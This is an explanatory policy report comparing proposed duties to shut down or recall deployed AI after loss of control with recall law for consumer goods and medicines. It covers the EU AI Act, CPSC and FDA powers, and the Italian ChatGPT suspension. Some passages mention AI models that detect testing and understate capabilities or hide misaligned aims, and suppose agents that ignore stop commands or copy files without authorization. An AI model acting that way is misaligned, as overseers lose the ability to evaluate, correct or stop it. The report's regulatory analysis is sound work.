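# Legal duties to take deployed AI out of service after loss of control, compared with recall law

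## What it means to take a deployed AI system out of service

A take-down duty is a legal duty to restrict, suspend or end the operation of an AI system that is already in use. Lawmakers have begun to consider such duties for loss of control. Loss of control means that those responsible for an AI system cannot reliably direct, limit or stop it, though legal texts word the idea differently. In June 2026, two of Anthropic's Claude models went offline under an order, and bills and recommendations on emergency shutdown followed between July and November.

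The law has long dealt with dangerous goods already on the market. Manufacturers recall toasters, regulators withdraw medicines, and carmakers repair faulty vehicles under safety recalls. Much of the debate about AI borrows from that experience, including the word "recall". How well the comparison works depends on how an AI model reaches its users, because that determines what anyone can switch off.

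### From training to use

A developer trains a model by running very large amounts of data through a computation that gradually adjusts billions of numbers, called the model weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model to produce outputs, which is known as inference. With a hosted model, the weights stay on servers controlled by the developer or its cloud partners. Customers send requests over the internet through an application programming interface (API) and receive text, code or images in return.

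Other companies then build products on top of the model. ChatGPT is a conversational interface to a large language model (Fortune, 2023), and a bank's help desk or a hospital's letter-writing tool may reach a similar model through an API. An agent is a program that lets a model carry out a series of steps, such as searching files, running code or sending messages, with little human involvement. *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (Brown, 2023) describes the result as a network of actors who each answer for some part of a system's training and development. Under EU law, the provider is whoever puts a model or system on the market, and the deployer is an organisation that uses the system in its own work. Stopping the model at the servers halts every product built on it, while stopping one product leaves the model running for everyone else.

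An open-weight model is one whose weights the developer has published for anyone to download. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, treat such a release as irreversible because anyone can then modify and run the model, and the developer cannot get it back. Safeguards are also relatively easy to remove once the weights are public, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight policy, concludes that a model which cannot be released safely must not be released. The developer must then exercise all control before release, when no take-down duty yet applies.

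A fine-tuned copy falls between these two cases. Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, to suit it to legal drafting or a company's style, for example. It produces new weights or a small add-on to the old ones, and the copy may run under a different name on the developer's servers or someone else's.

### Recall, withdrawal, suspension and decommissioning

A withdrawal ends further supply of a product but leaves it with the people who already own it. If a doll has buttons that could come off and choke a child, shops withdraw it by clearing it from their shelves. For a medicine, withdrawal also covers cancelling its approval. A recall means getting a product back from users, or repairing or disabling it in their hands, as when the doll's manufacturer asks parents to send it back or posts them a kit to fix the buttons. A suspension is a temporary stop that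 can be lifted when stated conditions are met, as when a health inspector closes a restaurant until the owner has got rid of the mice. Decommissioning takes something permanently out of service, whether it is then destroyed or kept, as when a city retires an old bus and sends it to a scrapyard or a museum.

A developer can retire an AI model and still keep its files, but the law sometimes requires the model to be destroyed. In a settlement with the weight-loss company WW International and its subsidiary Kurbo, the US Federal Trade Commission required the destruction of models and algorithms developed with personal information that their app had illegally collected from children. DataEthics calls this remedy "algorithmic disgorgement".

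The same four words lead to quite different actions depending on where the weights are.

| | Hosted model | Fine-tuned copy on the developer's servers | Downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | The developer cuts off existing users or repairs the model centrally | The developer first has to find every copy and its customer | The developer can only ask each holder to delete or update the files |
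| Withdrawal | The developer accepts no new customers | The developer stops making new copies | The developer removes the download page; existing copies keep working |
| Suspension | Access stops until the developer meets the conditions | The stop has to name the copy as well as the original | Holders may pause if they choose to |
| Decommissioning | Inference ends for good; the developer keeps or deletes the weights | The copy ends too, though someone who kept the training examples could rebuild it from a surviving original | Nobody can guarantee it while one copy survives |

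For a hosted model, withdrawal and recall are nearly the same, because every answer comes from the developer's servers and a developer that ends all supply also ends all use. A developer can withdraw a downloadable model in minutes but may never finish recalling the copies people have already downloaded.

EU lawmakers changed the definition of recall while drafting the AI Act. *Regulation (EU) 2023/988 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), the EU's general law on consumer product safety, defines recall as a measure to achieve the return of a product that consumers already have. The draft AI Act likewise defined it as the return of an AI system to its provider, which makes little sense for a service that users reach through a browser. The final definition, on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, adds "taking out of service or disabling the use" of the system. The 2026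 amendments did not change that wording, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3* shows.

The definition is unclear in two ways. First, it covers systems made available to deployers, a term that in the Act excludes people who use AI in a purely personal, non-professional way. Read literally, it therefore fits a chatbot in an office better than the same chatbot on a teenager's phone. Second, it covers only AI systems, but according to the European Commission's *Article 93* page, the Commission may request that a provider "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". The Act's list of definitions does not define recalling a model, as distinct from recalling the products that other companies have built on it.

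### The five parts of a take-down duty

Any take-down duty has five elements. The trigger is the set of facts that, once established, activates the duty. The decision-maker judges whether those facts exist, and can be a regulator, a minister, a court or the company itself. The duty-bearer is the party that must act. The measure is what that party must do, from switching off one function to deleting the weights. Proof of completion is the evidence that the system is off, or that the restriction holds, together with a rule about who may accept that evidence.

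EU consumer law specifies all five for an ordinary product. A manufacturer that has reason to believe, from information it holds, that its product is dangerous must immediately take corrective measures, including withdrawal or recall where appropriate. It must also warn consumers and inform the authorities. The trigger is danger, and the manufacturer is both decision-maker and duty-bearer. The authorities may ask for regular progress reports and decide whether or when the measure counts as complete.

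*Recall and Withdrawal of AI systems*, by the AI ethicist Alessio Tartaro, adapts ISO 10393, an international guideline on consumer product recalls, to AI. Tartaro advises organisations to set thresholds for action in advance, name the people with authority to end a deployment, and keep a record of every instance of the system in use, with its location and the party responsible. The measures include remote deactivation and rolling the system back to an earlier version. Afterwards, the organisation should assess for itself whether the recall worked. This advice has no legal force.

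### Duties that bind on knowledge and duties to obey an order

Some take-down duties are self-executing, meaning they bind the company as soon as it knows, or has reason to know, the relevant facts. Others begin only when a public authority issues an order. The AI Act contains both. According to the European Commission's *Article 20* page, if the provider of a high-risk system (the Act's category for uses such as hiring and education) has reason to consider that the system breaches the Act, it must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system, as appropriate. Under the procedure on the Commission's *Article 79* page, a national market surveillance authority, the body that polices product rules, evaluates a system that it has reason to think presents a risk. If the authority finds a breach, it requires the operator to correct, withdraw or recall the system within at most 15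 working days. If the operator does not take adequate action in time, the authority must take provisional measures to restrict, withdraw or recall the system.

The power to order a system out of service has applied since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 79*. The provider's own duty begins later, on 2 December 2027 for one group of high-risk systems and on 2 August 2028 for the other, according to the same site.

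After a loss of control, it matters whether the duty to withdraw a system is self-executing or depends on an order. The company usually learns of trouble first, because the logs and test results are on its own machines, and a self-executing duty requires it to act without waiting for an order. But the company must then judge its own product while revenue is at stake, and outsiders may discover a bad judgement only after the harm. An order moves the judgement outside the company but takes time. A delay of fifteen working days (three weeks) may be tolerable for a biased hiring tool but is far too long for an agent that is copying files without authorization.

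A provider's duty to correct or disable an AI system arises from a breach of the Act, whereas consumer product law bases the duty on danger. An AI provider that becomes aware of a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights must investigate the causes and inform the authorities, but the article does not require it to switch the system off because of danger alone.

### ChatGPT in Italy and the idea of AI recall

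The best-known early case of a regulator interrupting a general-purpose chatbot began on 20 March 2023, when a data leak let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, issued an urgent order against the developer, OpenAI. Liguori and Foco (2023), in *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation*, list the Garante's findings: OpenAI had not properly informed people whose data it collected, had no valid legal basis for training on that data, produced inaccurate statements about individuals, and had no way to check users' ages.

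The order temporarily limited the processing of data about people in Italy, under a power in the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law. It did not explicitly require OpenAI to switch off ChatGPT, but OpenAI complied by blocking access from Italy. Accounts differ on the timetable. Fortune reported that the company had 20 days to comply or face a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of global revenue, whichever was higher. Liguori and Foco, lawyers describing the decision itself, write that the limitation took effect as soon as OpenAI received it, and that the company had 20 days to report what it had done. The lawyers' account is more precise, and it separates the duty to limit processing from the duty to show that this had been done.

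This was a suspension in the strict sense, because the Garante soon stated the terms for lifting it. Its statement of 12 April, *ChatGPT* (2023), gave OpenAI until 30 April to publish a clear privacy notice, change the legal basis it claimed for training, and let people correct or erase false data about themselves. It also required an age gate at registration, and a fuller age verification system by 30 September. DW reported that service returned on 28 April with new privacy options and age checks. Italian users had been without it for about four weeks.

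Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, later fined OpenAI €15 million. The Court of Rome annulled the fine on 18 March 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine*. PPC Land reports that the court found Italy had no right to judge OpenAI at all; it did not clear the company of the violations. A regulator can evidently get a service switched off within days and have a court find three years later that it lacked the authority to act.

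While the Italian suspension was still in force, *Large language models don't need a pause on research* (Sutcliffe, 2023) called for an immediate product recall of such models. Tartaro took up the idea the same year in a scholarly article, *When things go wrong*, published in AI and Ethics. The article used three cases, the first of which was the Italian suspension. In the second, Meta took down Galactica, a model meant to help scientists, three days after its launch in November 2022 because it had invented plausible references to nonexistent papers. In the third, the image generator Midjourney suspended free trials after users spread realistic fake pictures of public figures.

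From these cases the article drew a wide definition of recall as any action that temporarily or permanently prevents the use of a faulty AI system and so avoids harm. It also proposed a trigger based on how makers of self-driving cars specify the conditions in which a vehicle may operate, such as a maximum intensity of rain. The article suggested drawing a similar boundary from the ethical norms of each field and recalling a system that crosses it. The definition usefully shows that recall need not involve returning a physical product. But it is too loose for a statute because it covers both pausing a free trial and deleting a model, and the article concedes that the ethical boundary will be somewhat blurred and will shift with context. The cases are also limited as evidence about loss of control, because in all three the company could stop its product whenever it chose and the only open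 question was whether it should.

### Where the comparison may fail

The comparison with recall is tempting partly because European lawmakers built it into the AI Act. The Act is essentially product safety legislation, as Smuha (2025) points out in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024*, and its definition of withdrawal closely follows the one in consumer law. Software also seems to spare customers the work of returning a product, since a developer can disable a hosted model for millions of people without their help.

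That speed creates a problem that a doll recall does not have, because every user loses the service at once, including any hospital or business that relies on it. The stop is therefore only as safe as the fallback, meaning the earlier model, other system or manual process that takes over. A remote stop can also be incomplete. A block on one country, like the Italian one, depends on users' apparent location, which they can change with a virtual private network.

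Copying is a harder problem because model weights are easy to duplicate and nobody has to count the copies made after the first download. Consumer law asks a manufacturer that reports a dangerous product to state, if it can, how many units are still circulating in each member state. For dolls, the factory has production figures and shops have sales records. Modified copies of a model also raise the question of who is responsible. A consumer law rule for physical goods might carry over. Under that rule, a business that substantially modifies a product, "by physical or digital means", takes on the manufacturer's duties when the change affects safety in a way the original risk assessment did not foresee. But the rule does not cover consumers who alter a product for their own use, and anyone with a powerful enough computer at home can fine-tune a small open-weight model.

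The largest difference is that the product may act by itself. Product law already covers goods that change after sale; the consumer regulation directs assessors to consider a product's "evolving, learning and predictive functionalities" where its nature requires this. But the law still assumes that a manufacturer can stop its product if it decides to, and after loss of control that can no longer be assumed. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* also warns that a model may detect that it is being tested, and may then understate its harmful capabilities or conceal that its aims differ from those its developers intended. Good behaviour under test is therefore weaker evidence of a successful repair for an AI system than for a toaster, which behaves the same way whether or not it is being inspected. An authority deciding whether to lift a suspension would need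 records from the servers as well as the system's own answers.

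## How consumer product recalls work

In the United States, the Consumer Product Safety Act of 1972 governs most recalls of household goods, and a federal agency, the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), enforces it. Companies negotiate most recalls with the agency's staff. If negotiation fails, the CPSC can order a recall after a hearing, or ask a federal court to order one when the danger is imminent.

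### From the first complaint to a report

The Lakkzoom immersion heater is a metal tube that heats water in a bath or bucket. In late 2022, buyers began reporting in online reviews that it was catching fire, according to the Department of Justice's *Complaint for Permanent Declaratory and Ancillary Relief* (2026). When CPSC technicians later plugged in the heater without putting it in water, flames escaped after about a minute.

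The Commission can order a recall only if it finds a "substantial product hazard". Section 15 of the Act (15 U.S.C. § 2064) defines this as either a violation of a safety rule that creates a substantial risk of injury to the public, or a defect that creates such a risk because of its pattern, the number of defective products sold, the severity of the risk or some other reason. A single defective unit can be enough if the possible injury is serious, according to *16 CFR Part 1115*, the CPSC regulation that interprets the section.

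The regulation defines "defect" broadly. A product can be defective even if the factory made it as designed. For example, if a garage fan is supposed to start when carbon monoxide reaches a dangerous level but does not, it is defective even if nobody knows why it fails. But a knife is not defective just because it is sharp, since the sharpness that can hurt someone also makes the knife useful.

The threshold for telling the agency is lower. Manufacturers, distributors and retailers must report within 24 hours of obtaining information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a product breaches a safety rule, has a defect that *could* create a substantial hazard, or creates an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death. A company that is unsure may investigate first, normally for no more than 10 working days, after which the CPSC assumes that the company knows whatever a diligent investigation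 would have found. The regulation also allows up to five working days for information to get from an employee who can recognize its importance to the chief executive or the person in charge of reporting. If a company uses both periods in full, one after the other, the agency may hear about a problem three weeks after the company receives its first complaint.

Several rules reduce the risks of reporting for a company. It may deny in the report that its product is defective. The CPSC generally keeps reports confidential until it files a complaint, reaches a settlement or publishes a health or safety finding. CPSC staff advise companies, "when in doubt, report", and the duty to report applies even if no one has been injured. Many reports lead to no corrective action.

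### Negotiated recalls

A company that agrees to act signs a corrective action plan, which describes the hazard, the remedy, how it will notify owners and what will happen to returned units. The plan is not legally binding, but the Commission can reject an inadequate plan and start proceedings, or seek broader action if new facts emerge.

Under CPSC's *Fast Track Recall Program*, a company immediately stops selling the product and offers consumers a refund, repair or replacement. In return, CPSC staff do not make a preliminary finding that the product is hazardous. The arrangement also lets the agency get the product off the shelves without first having to prove a hazard. The company's recall plan must be ready to implement within 20 working days, according to CPSC's *Fast Track Questions*, and must include a joint news release, letters to distributors and a system for handling returns.

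Federal law prohibits anyone from selling a recalled product, even if the company recalled it voluntarily in consultation with the CPSC. The prohibition does not stop owners from using the product.

### Orders and lawsuits

If a company refuses to act, the Commission can order it to stop distribution, warn the public, and repair, replace or refund the product. The Commission must first offer a hearing. Congress gave the Commission the choice among the three remedies in 2008, and that statute overrides the regulation, which still describes the company as choosing. The company must submit a plan for approval, and the Commission can amend the plan if it proves ineffective. While the case is pending, a court can halt distribution for up to 30 days at a time.

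Section 12 of the Act gives the Commission a faster route, which is to sue over an "imminently hazardous" product. The U.S. Code defines this as one that presents an "imminent and unreasonable risk of death, serious illness, or severe personal injury". The court can order a recall, among other relief. Once it sues, the Commission can also issue its own order without a hearing. If the court then finds no imminent hazard, the Commission must rescind any order to stop distribution or warn the public.

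The agency has rarely used this power. According to the CPSC (2026), the lawsuit that the Justice Department filed over the Lakkzoom heaters on 22 July 2026 was the first of its kind in nearly four decades. By then the companies had sold more than 98,000 heaters, and the agency had identified at least 235 fire-related incidents since December 2022. The law may not explain all of the delay. Arnold & Porter's *A New Era in CPSC Enforcement* (2026) notes that neither the complaint nor the public warning indicates whether the agency had first asked for a voluntary recall.

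Winning the case may not get the heaters out of people's homes either. The manufacturer and seller are in China, and the law firm Arnold & Porter considers the practical effect of an order unclear because the companies may have no presence in the United States. The maker of another Chinese immersion heater did not respond to requests for information or a recall, and the CPSC (2025) issued a public warning. The agency also lacked a quorum of commissioners when the lawsuit began, though the Senate has since approved two new ones, according to MSLaw's *Recapping a Busy Few Weeks at the Consumer Product Safety Commission*.

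### Amazon as a distributor

The Lakkzoom heaters passed through a large e-commerce platform's American warehouses, but the government did not sue the platform. The Commission had already brought another case over whether such a platform must carry out a recall. In July 2021 it authorized a complaint against Amazon over goods that other companies sold through Fulfillment by Amazon, a programme in which Amazon stores and ships their products. The goods included faulty carbon monoxide detectors, hair dryers without protection against electrocution, and children's sleepwear that did not meet flammability standards.

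Under the Act, a distributor is anyone who receives or buys a consumer product to distribute it commercially, as Arnold & Porter's *Amazon Is a CPSA Distributor of Products* (2024) explains. Amazon replied that it never owned the goods. It argued that it was instead a third-party logistics provider, a separate category for a company that "solely receives, holds or otherwise transports" a product without taking title to it, according to Modern Distribution Management's *Amazon Sues CPSC Over Product Recall Liability*. Much therefore depends on whether Amazon did more than receive, hold or transport the products.

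An administrative law judge ruled that Amazon was a distributor, and CPSC records show that both sides appealed parts of the ruling. In July 2024 the Commission unanimously agreed that Amazon was a distributor. According to the Consumer Federation of America (2025), the Commission's final order in January 2025 required Amazon to refund any consumer who submitted proof of destroying or disposing of an affected product, and to file monthly progress reports for five years. Amazon (2025) challenged the Commission in federal court in Maryland that March. Product Safety Letter's *Amazon-CPSC Settlement Pushed Back to at Least April* (2026) reported that the two sides were still discussing a settlement in early 2026.

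On 24 November 2026, the court dismissed Amazon's challenge to CPSC orders covering more than 400,000 products. Amazon said it was reviewing its options and had already carried out many of the remedies, according to Morningstar's *Judge Dismisses Amazon Challenge to Consumer Product Safety Commission Orders* (2026). Getting a court ruling on which company had to act had taken more than five years.

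### The European rules

The EU's General Product Safety Regulation, which has applied since December 2024, assigns more of these duties in advance. US law requires a company to report a hazard on its own initiative, but the company normally has no duty to recall the product until it is ordered to. Under the EU regulation, a manufacturer's duty applies without an order. An importer must tell the manufacturer and make sure corrective measures are taken, acting itself if nobody else has. Distributors must also make sure that the necessary measures are taken and that the authorities know about the danger.

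Online marketplaces must remove a dangerous product's listing within two working days of an authority's order. When they know of a recall, they must also directly notify the people who bought the product through them. The regulation also bars a product from the market unless a business established in the EU takes responsibility for certain safety tasks. If the product has no manufacturer, importer or authorised representative in the EU, that business can be the warehouse company that stores and ships it. This gives authorities a business in their jurisdiction to act against, which the US government may lack in the heater case.

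EU recall notices must carry the heading "Product safety recall", describe the product and the hazard, and tell consumers to stop using the product immediately. They may not play down the danger with words such as "voluntary" or "precautionary", or by mentioning that nobody has reported an accident. A seller must use the customer data it holds to reach buyers directly. If it cannot reach them all, it must also publish the notice as widely as possible.

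The remedy must be free. In the EU, consumers normally choose between at least two of repair, replacement and refund, but the company may offer only one if the others are impossible or disproportionately expensive. A refund must at least equal the price paid. Under the US statute, the Consumer Product Safety Commission selects the remedy, and a refund can be smaller if the consumer has owned the product for a year or more.

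### How many products come back

CPSC's *Recall Effectiveness Workshop Report* (2018) gives an overall correction rate of 65% across 865 closed cases from the 2014 to 2016 financial years. A correction means the company has repaired, replaced or refunded a unit, or otherwise dealt with it. The figure covers products still held by manufacturers, distributors and retailers as well as those in people's homes, so it overstates the correction rate for products that consumers already own. Suppose a company has made 1,000 faulty kettles, of which 600 are still in shops and 400 are in kitchens. If it recovers all 600 from the shops but only 24 from the kitchens, its overall correction rate is 62%, while the rate for kettles in kitchens is 6%.

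How many owners respond to a recall depends heavily on whether the company can contact them. Registria (2018) cites CPSC figures for the 2013 to 2016 financial years, which show a correction rate of 6% for recalls announced only by press release and 50% for those in which companies contacted consumers directly by mail, phone or email. Registria sells product registration services, so it has an interest in the comparison, but CPSC's *Recall Effectiveness* (2018) also describes direct notice as the most effective kind. Direct notice may not account for the whole gap, because companies are more likely to have contact details for buyers of expensive goods, who also have more reason to claim a remedy.

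According to CPSC's *Recall Effectiveness Workshop Transcripts* (2018), many consumers do not claim a free remedy, particularly for an inexpensive product, and may just throw the product away. In a study of 32 recalls, the CPSC found that about 25% of the consumers believed to be using the products contacted the company. It added that some owners keep a product but use it more carefully. Correction rates therefore probably understate the safety gained from a recall. Injury figures from after the recall would be a better measure of success, but they are harder to collect than counts of returned products.

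### Liability for failing to warn or recall

People injured by a product may also sue the company. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, summarises US common law on such lawsuits in its 1998 *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*. The Restatement does not bind courts, though many draw on it.

Section 10 makes a seller liable for harm caused by its failure to warn after a sale, if a reasonable seller would have warned. Four conditions must hold: the seller knows or should know of a substantial risk; it can identify the people to warn and reasonably assume that they are unaware of the risk; it can get them a warning they can act on; and the risk is great enough to justify the burden of warning them. The duty can apply even if the product was not defective when sold.

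Section 11, on recall, is much narrower. A seller is liable for failing to recall a product only if a government directive specifically requires the recall or the seller has undertaken one itself, and the seller then fails to act reasonably. The Institute reasoned that recalls are expensive and that agencies are better placed than courts to gather the information needed to judge them. Without this limit, a carmaker that invented a better brake might have to recall every car with the old one. Awkwardly, a company that volunteers for a recall and handles it carelessly takes on a liability it could have avoided by doing nothing. But a company that does nothing can still be liable for injuries from a defect that existed at the time of sale.

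### What carries over to AI

The duty to report on suspicion would suit AI well. If an agent does not stop when commanded, its developer may need weeks to find out whether the fault lies in the model or in the surrounding software. Under a rule like the one for the garage fan, the developer would have to report the failure before it knew the cause. It could report within a day, deny that it had lost control, and keep investigating. But ten working days to decide whether to report would be too long if the agent were still running.

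The developer of a hosted model can contact its customers directly more easily than a kettle manufacturer can, because every customer has an account. But the developer may not know who uses the products its customers build. If a bank builds its help desk on the model, only the bank can readily warn the people who use it. The EU duty on marketplaces to notify their buyers could be adapted to businesses that build products on a model through its API, so that they would have to notify their own users.

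Consumer recalls are less effective because they depend on owners to cooperate. A company that hosts an AI model can shut it down without its users' help, but downloaded weights are harder to recall than consumer products because the people who hold copies have no refund to claim. A ban on sharing recalled weights, like the US ban on selling recalled goods, could slow the spread of new copies but would not stop people from running the copies they already have.

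The legal definition of "product" is another obstacle to applying recall law to AI. The Consumer Product Safety Act covers articles made or distributed for consumers to use at home, at school or in recreation. A model that a bank uses over the internet does not fit that description well, and even a household chatbot may count as a service. The Restatement also excludes services from its definition of a product, so a court might never consider whether a developer should have recalled its model. Some US bills would classify AI models as products, while the EU's AI Act avoids the problem by regulating AI systems by name.

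## How medicines and medical devices are withdrawn

A medicine can harm some of the people who take it and still be worth keeping on the market. Chemotherapy damages healthy cells along with tumours, but doctors prescribe it because untreated cancer is usually worse. Regulators therefore weigh a medicine's benefits against its risks and consider what else patients could use. The same reasoning would not justify selling a kettle that gives a few owners electric shocks, since other kettles boil water just as well.

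Like medicines, some AI models are both useful and hazardous. Suppose a model finds security holes in hospital software before criminals do, but sometimes keeps working after its operator tells it to stop. The model would fail a test based on defect alone because it ignores the command. A benefit-risk test would also take into account the holes that nobody would find without the model, and whether another model could do the work. The comparison with medicine is weaker on who bears the risk. A patient who takes a risky pill may also benefit from it, whereas a model that escapes control may harm people who never used it.

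### Recalls by the company

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines and medical devices in the United States, relies mainly on companies to recall their own products. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Enforcement Policy* describes recall as voluntary. FDA can request a recall in urgent situations, and if the company refuses, it can go to court to have the goods seized. A recall can mean removing a product or correcting it where it is, for instance by changing the label. The regulation uses "market withdrawal" for a much milder step than recall, the removal of a product that involves a minor violation or none, such as routine stock rotation.

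A committee of FDA scientists evaluates the hazard, considering any injuries so far, the likelihood and seriousness of further harm, and the people most at risk, such as children or surgical patients. FDA then assigns the recall to a class. Class I covers products with a reasonable probability of causing serious harm or death. Class II covers temporary or reversible harm, or a remote probability of serious harm, and Class III covers products unlikely to cause any harm. These definitions were still in the eCFR, the government's online edition of the regulations, in August 2026. A company does not have to wait for FDA's review before it starts removing the product.

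The recall plan sets how far down the supply chain the recall goes (its depth), whether to wholesalers, to shops and pharmacies, or all the way to patients. It must also take account of the "continued availability of essential products".

The company then normally carries out effectiveness checks to establish whether everyone at the chosen depth has received the notice and acted on it. If it has supplied 500 pharmacies, a Level A check means contacting all of them, Level B more than 50 but not all, Level C 50, Level D 10 and Level E none. FDA also requests periodic progress reports, according to the eCFR's *Recall status reports*.

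Sampling is a reasonable way to check a pill recall, because a missed bottle can harm only the few people who take pills from it. It would be a poor way to check that a dangerous AI model has been withdrawn, since one missed copy could serve thousands of users.

### Orders to recall

FDA has stronger powers over medical devices. Under the U.S. Code's *Notification and other remedies*, if FDA finds a reasonable probability that a device would cause serious harm or death, it must order the responsible company to stop distribution immediately. The company must also tell health professionals and hospitals to stop using the device. The company can have an informal hearing within 10 days of the order, and FDA must cancel the order if the grounds prove inadequate.

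FDA later amends the order to require a recall. If nobody requests a hearing or review, it must do so within 15 working days, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Mandatory recall order*. The amended order sets a timetable and requires progress reports. It cannot require recall from individual patients, some of whom may have the device implanted, but they must receive notice of the risk. It also cannot require recall from a hospital if FDA determines that removing the device would be more dangerous than leaving it in use.

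FDA has no power to order recalls of most medicines. FDA's *FY 2025 Legislative Proposals* list exceptions for biological products, such as vaccines, and for controlled substances, such as opioids. The agency reports that the great majority of drug companies agree to a recall when asked, but that some refuse or delay extensively. The *Protecting Americans from Unsafe Drugs Act of 2026*, a bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in March 2026, would extend FDA's recall power over controlled substances to all drugs.

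### Withdrawing or suspending approval

FDA can end the legal supply of a medicine by withdrawing the approval that a new drug needs. Under 21 U.S.C. § 355(e), the grounds for withdrawal include new evidence that the drug is unsafe, a lack of substantial evidence that it works, and an untrue statement of material fact in the application. FDA must first notify the company and offer a hearing, according to the eCFR's *Withdrawal of approval of an application or abbreviated application*.

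The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, *P.L. 75–717* (1938), as later amended, allows the Secretary of Health and Human Services to immediately suspend a medicine's approval if they find "an imminent hazard to the public health". The company then gets an expedited hearing. Only the Secretary, or whoever is acting as Secretary, can use this power. By contrast, under the U.S. Code's *Notification, nondistribution, and recall of controlled substances*, the director of FDA's drug centre can be authorised to order a recall of controlled substances.

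The Code of Federal Regulations' *Imminent hazard to the public health* allows an imminent hazard to be declared before anyone is injured, "at any point in the chain of events" that may lead to harm. The evidence must show that the danger needs immediate correction and should not continue during a hearing.

In 2026, a judge in a case about the abortion drug mifepristone asked whether FDA could act immediately to change the conditions on the drug's supply. Government lawyers cited the emergency power in their *Defendants Supplemental Brief* (2026). They noted that the Secretary may also suspend a supplemental application, which a company files to change the terms of an existing approval. The Secretary could therefore reverse a recent change without suspending the original approval. A similar power over AI could block a newly added capability and leave the older version in service.

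Suspending the approval of an original drug because of an imminent hazard also suspends the approvals of its generic copies, according to the eCFR. A shutdown order for an AI model could likewise cover every fine-tuned version. But FDA knows which generics exist because each one needed its own approval, and nobody keeps a comparable list of fine-tuned models.

### Phenformin

The imminent-hazard power was first used against phenformin, a diabetes pill that reached the US market in the late 1950s, according to *Drug repositioning in thyroid cancer treatment*. The drug could cause lactic acidosis, a build-up of acid in the blood that killed about half of those who developed it. In October 1976, an FDA advisory committee unanimously recommended taking phenformin off the market.

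According to *Memorandum and Order*, by the federal judge Corcoran, a consumer organisation called the Health Research Group petitioned for an emergency suspension on 22 April 1977. FDA began ordinary withdrawal proceedings in May, but these could have taken another six to twelve months. On 25 July, 94 days after the petition, the Secretary suspended approval and ordered general marketing to end within 90 days, by 23 October.

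FDA staff estimated that phenformin was killing four to 60 patients a month. If use had stayed constant, that rate would have meant 12 to 180 deaths during the 90-day delay. The Secretary accepted the delay so that most patients could move to other treatments in an orderly way. He also arranged a limited supply for the few for whom the benefits outweighed the risks.

Seven doctors and six patients sued. They argued that much of the data was old, so the hazard could not be imminent, and that the Secretary had no authority to phase in an emergency suspension or set up a limited-supply system. Judge Corcoran ruled against them in *Forsham v. Califano* on 25 October 1977, two days after general marketing ended. He decided only whether the Secretary had acted arbitrarily, not which side was right about the medicine.

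The Secretary had considered how severe and how likely the harm would be during ordinary proceedings, how the drug's sudden removal would affect patients, whether those proceedings would probably end in withdrawal anyway, and whether anything else could protect the public. Corcoran accepted these criteria and rejected the idea that an imminent hazard must be a crisis. It was enough that serious harm was substantially likely before ordinary proceedings could realistically finish. On this reading, the slower the ordinary procedure, the more hazards count as imminent. Whether imminence depends on the length of ordinary proceedings is also a question for the imminent catastrophic risk test in the proposed FRONTIER Act.

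The order relied on rough estimates. FDA staff put the rate of lactic acidosis among phenformin users at between 25 and 400 cases a year per 100,000. *Epidemiology of lactic acidosis in type 2 diabetes patients with metformin*, a later study of a related drug, cites a rate of 40 to 64 for phenformin. This suggests the true death toll was nearer the bottom of the official range, unless doctors missed many cases. But even the lowest estimate meant several deaths a month, and the judge did not require the Secretary to wait for a better one.

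### Vioxx and Makena

Merck's painkiller Vioxx went on sale in the United States in 1999 as an alternative to older drugs that could cause stomach bleeding. In March 2000, Merck received the results of VIGOR, a trial in about 8,000 people with rheumatoid arthritis. Patients on Vioxx had fewer serious stomach problems than those on an older drug, naproxen, but more of them had heart attacks (0.4%, against 0.1% on naproxen). Merck argued that naproxen might be protecting the heart. VIGOR had no placebo group, so it could not show whether Vioxx raised the risk or naproxen lowered it. In April 2002, FDA approved a label with information about the heart risk.

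A placebo-controlled trial called APPROVe, which tested whether Vioxx could prevent growths in the bowel, showed a higher risk of heart attacks and strokes after 18 months of treatment. The trial's safety board recommended stopping treatment in late September 2004, and Merck withdrew Vioxx worldwide on 30 September, without an order from the FDA. In February 2005, an FDA advisory committee voted 17 to 15 in favour of allowing the drug back on the market, but Merck never brought it back. The close vote shows how far experts can disagree about benefit and risk even when they have good trials.

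Makena, an injection meant to prevent premature birth, left the market mainly because it did not work. FDA gave it accelerated approval in 2011 on condition that the company ran a further trial to confirm the benefit. That trial, PROLONG, included about 1,700 women. The company announced in March 2019 that the trial had failed, with 11.0% of women on Makena giving birth before 35 weeks, against 11.5% on placebo. FDA's drug centre proposed withdrawal on 5 October 2020. The company contested the proposal, a public hearing followed two years later, and FDA withdrew approval on 6 April 2023.

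Congress changed the rules for withdrawing such drugs in December 2022, but a note in the U.S. Code exempts proceedings that had already begun, such as Makena's.

| | Phenformin | Vioxx | Makena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early strong signal | Advisers unanimously recommend removal, October 1976 | VIGOR results, March 2000 | PROLONG results, March 2019 |
| Step that led directly to removal | Petition, 22 April 1977 | Safety board's advice, late September 2004 | FDA proposal, 5 October 2020 |
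| End of general supply | 23 October 1977 | 30 September 2004 | 6 April 2023 |
| Time from signal to removal | About 1 year | About 4½ years | About 4 years |
| Time from that direct step to removal | 6 months | About a week | 2½ years |

These figures depend on the starting point, and doctors had reported lactic acidosis in phenformin patients well before October 1976. But the differences are large. Merck withdrew Vioxx quickly once it accepted the evidence, while the maker of Makena used its right to a hearing to keep the drug on sale for two and a half years.

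### Suspension in the European Union

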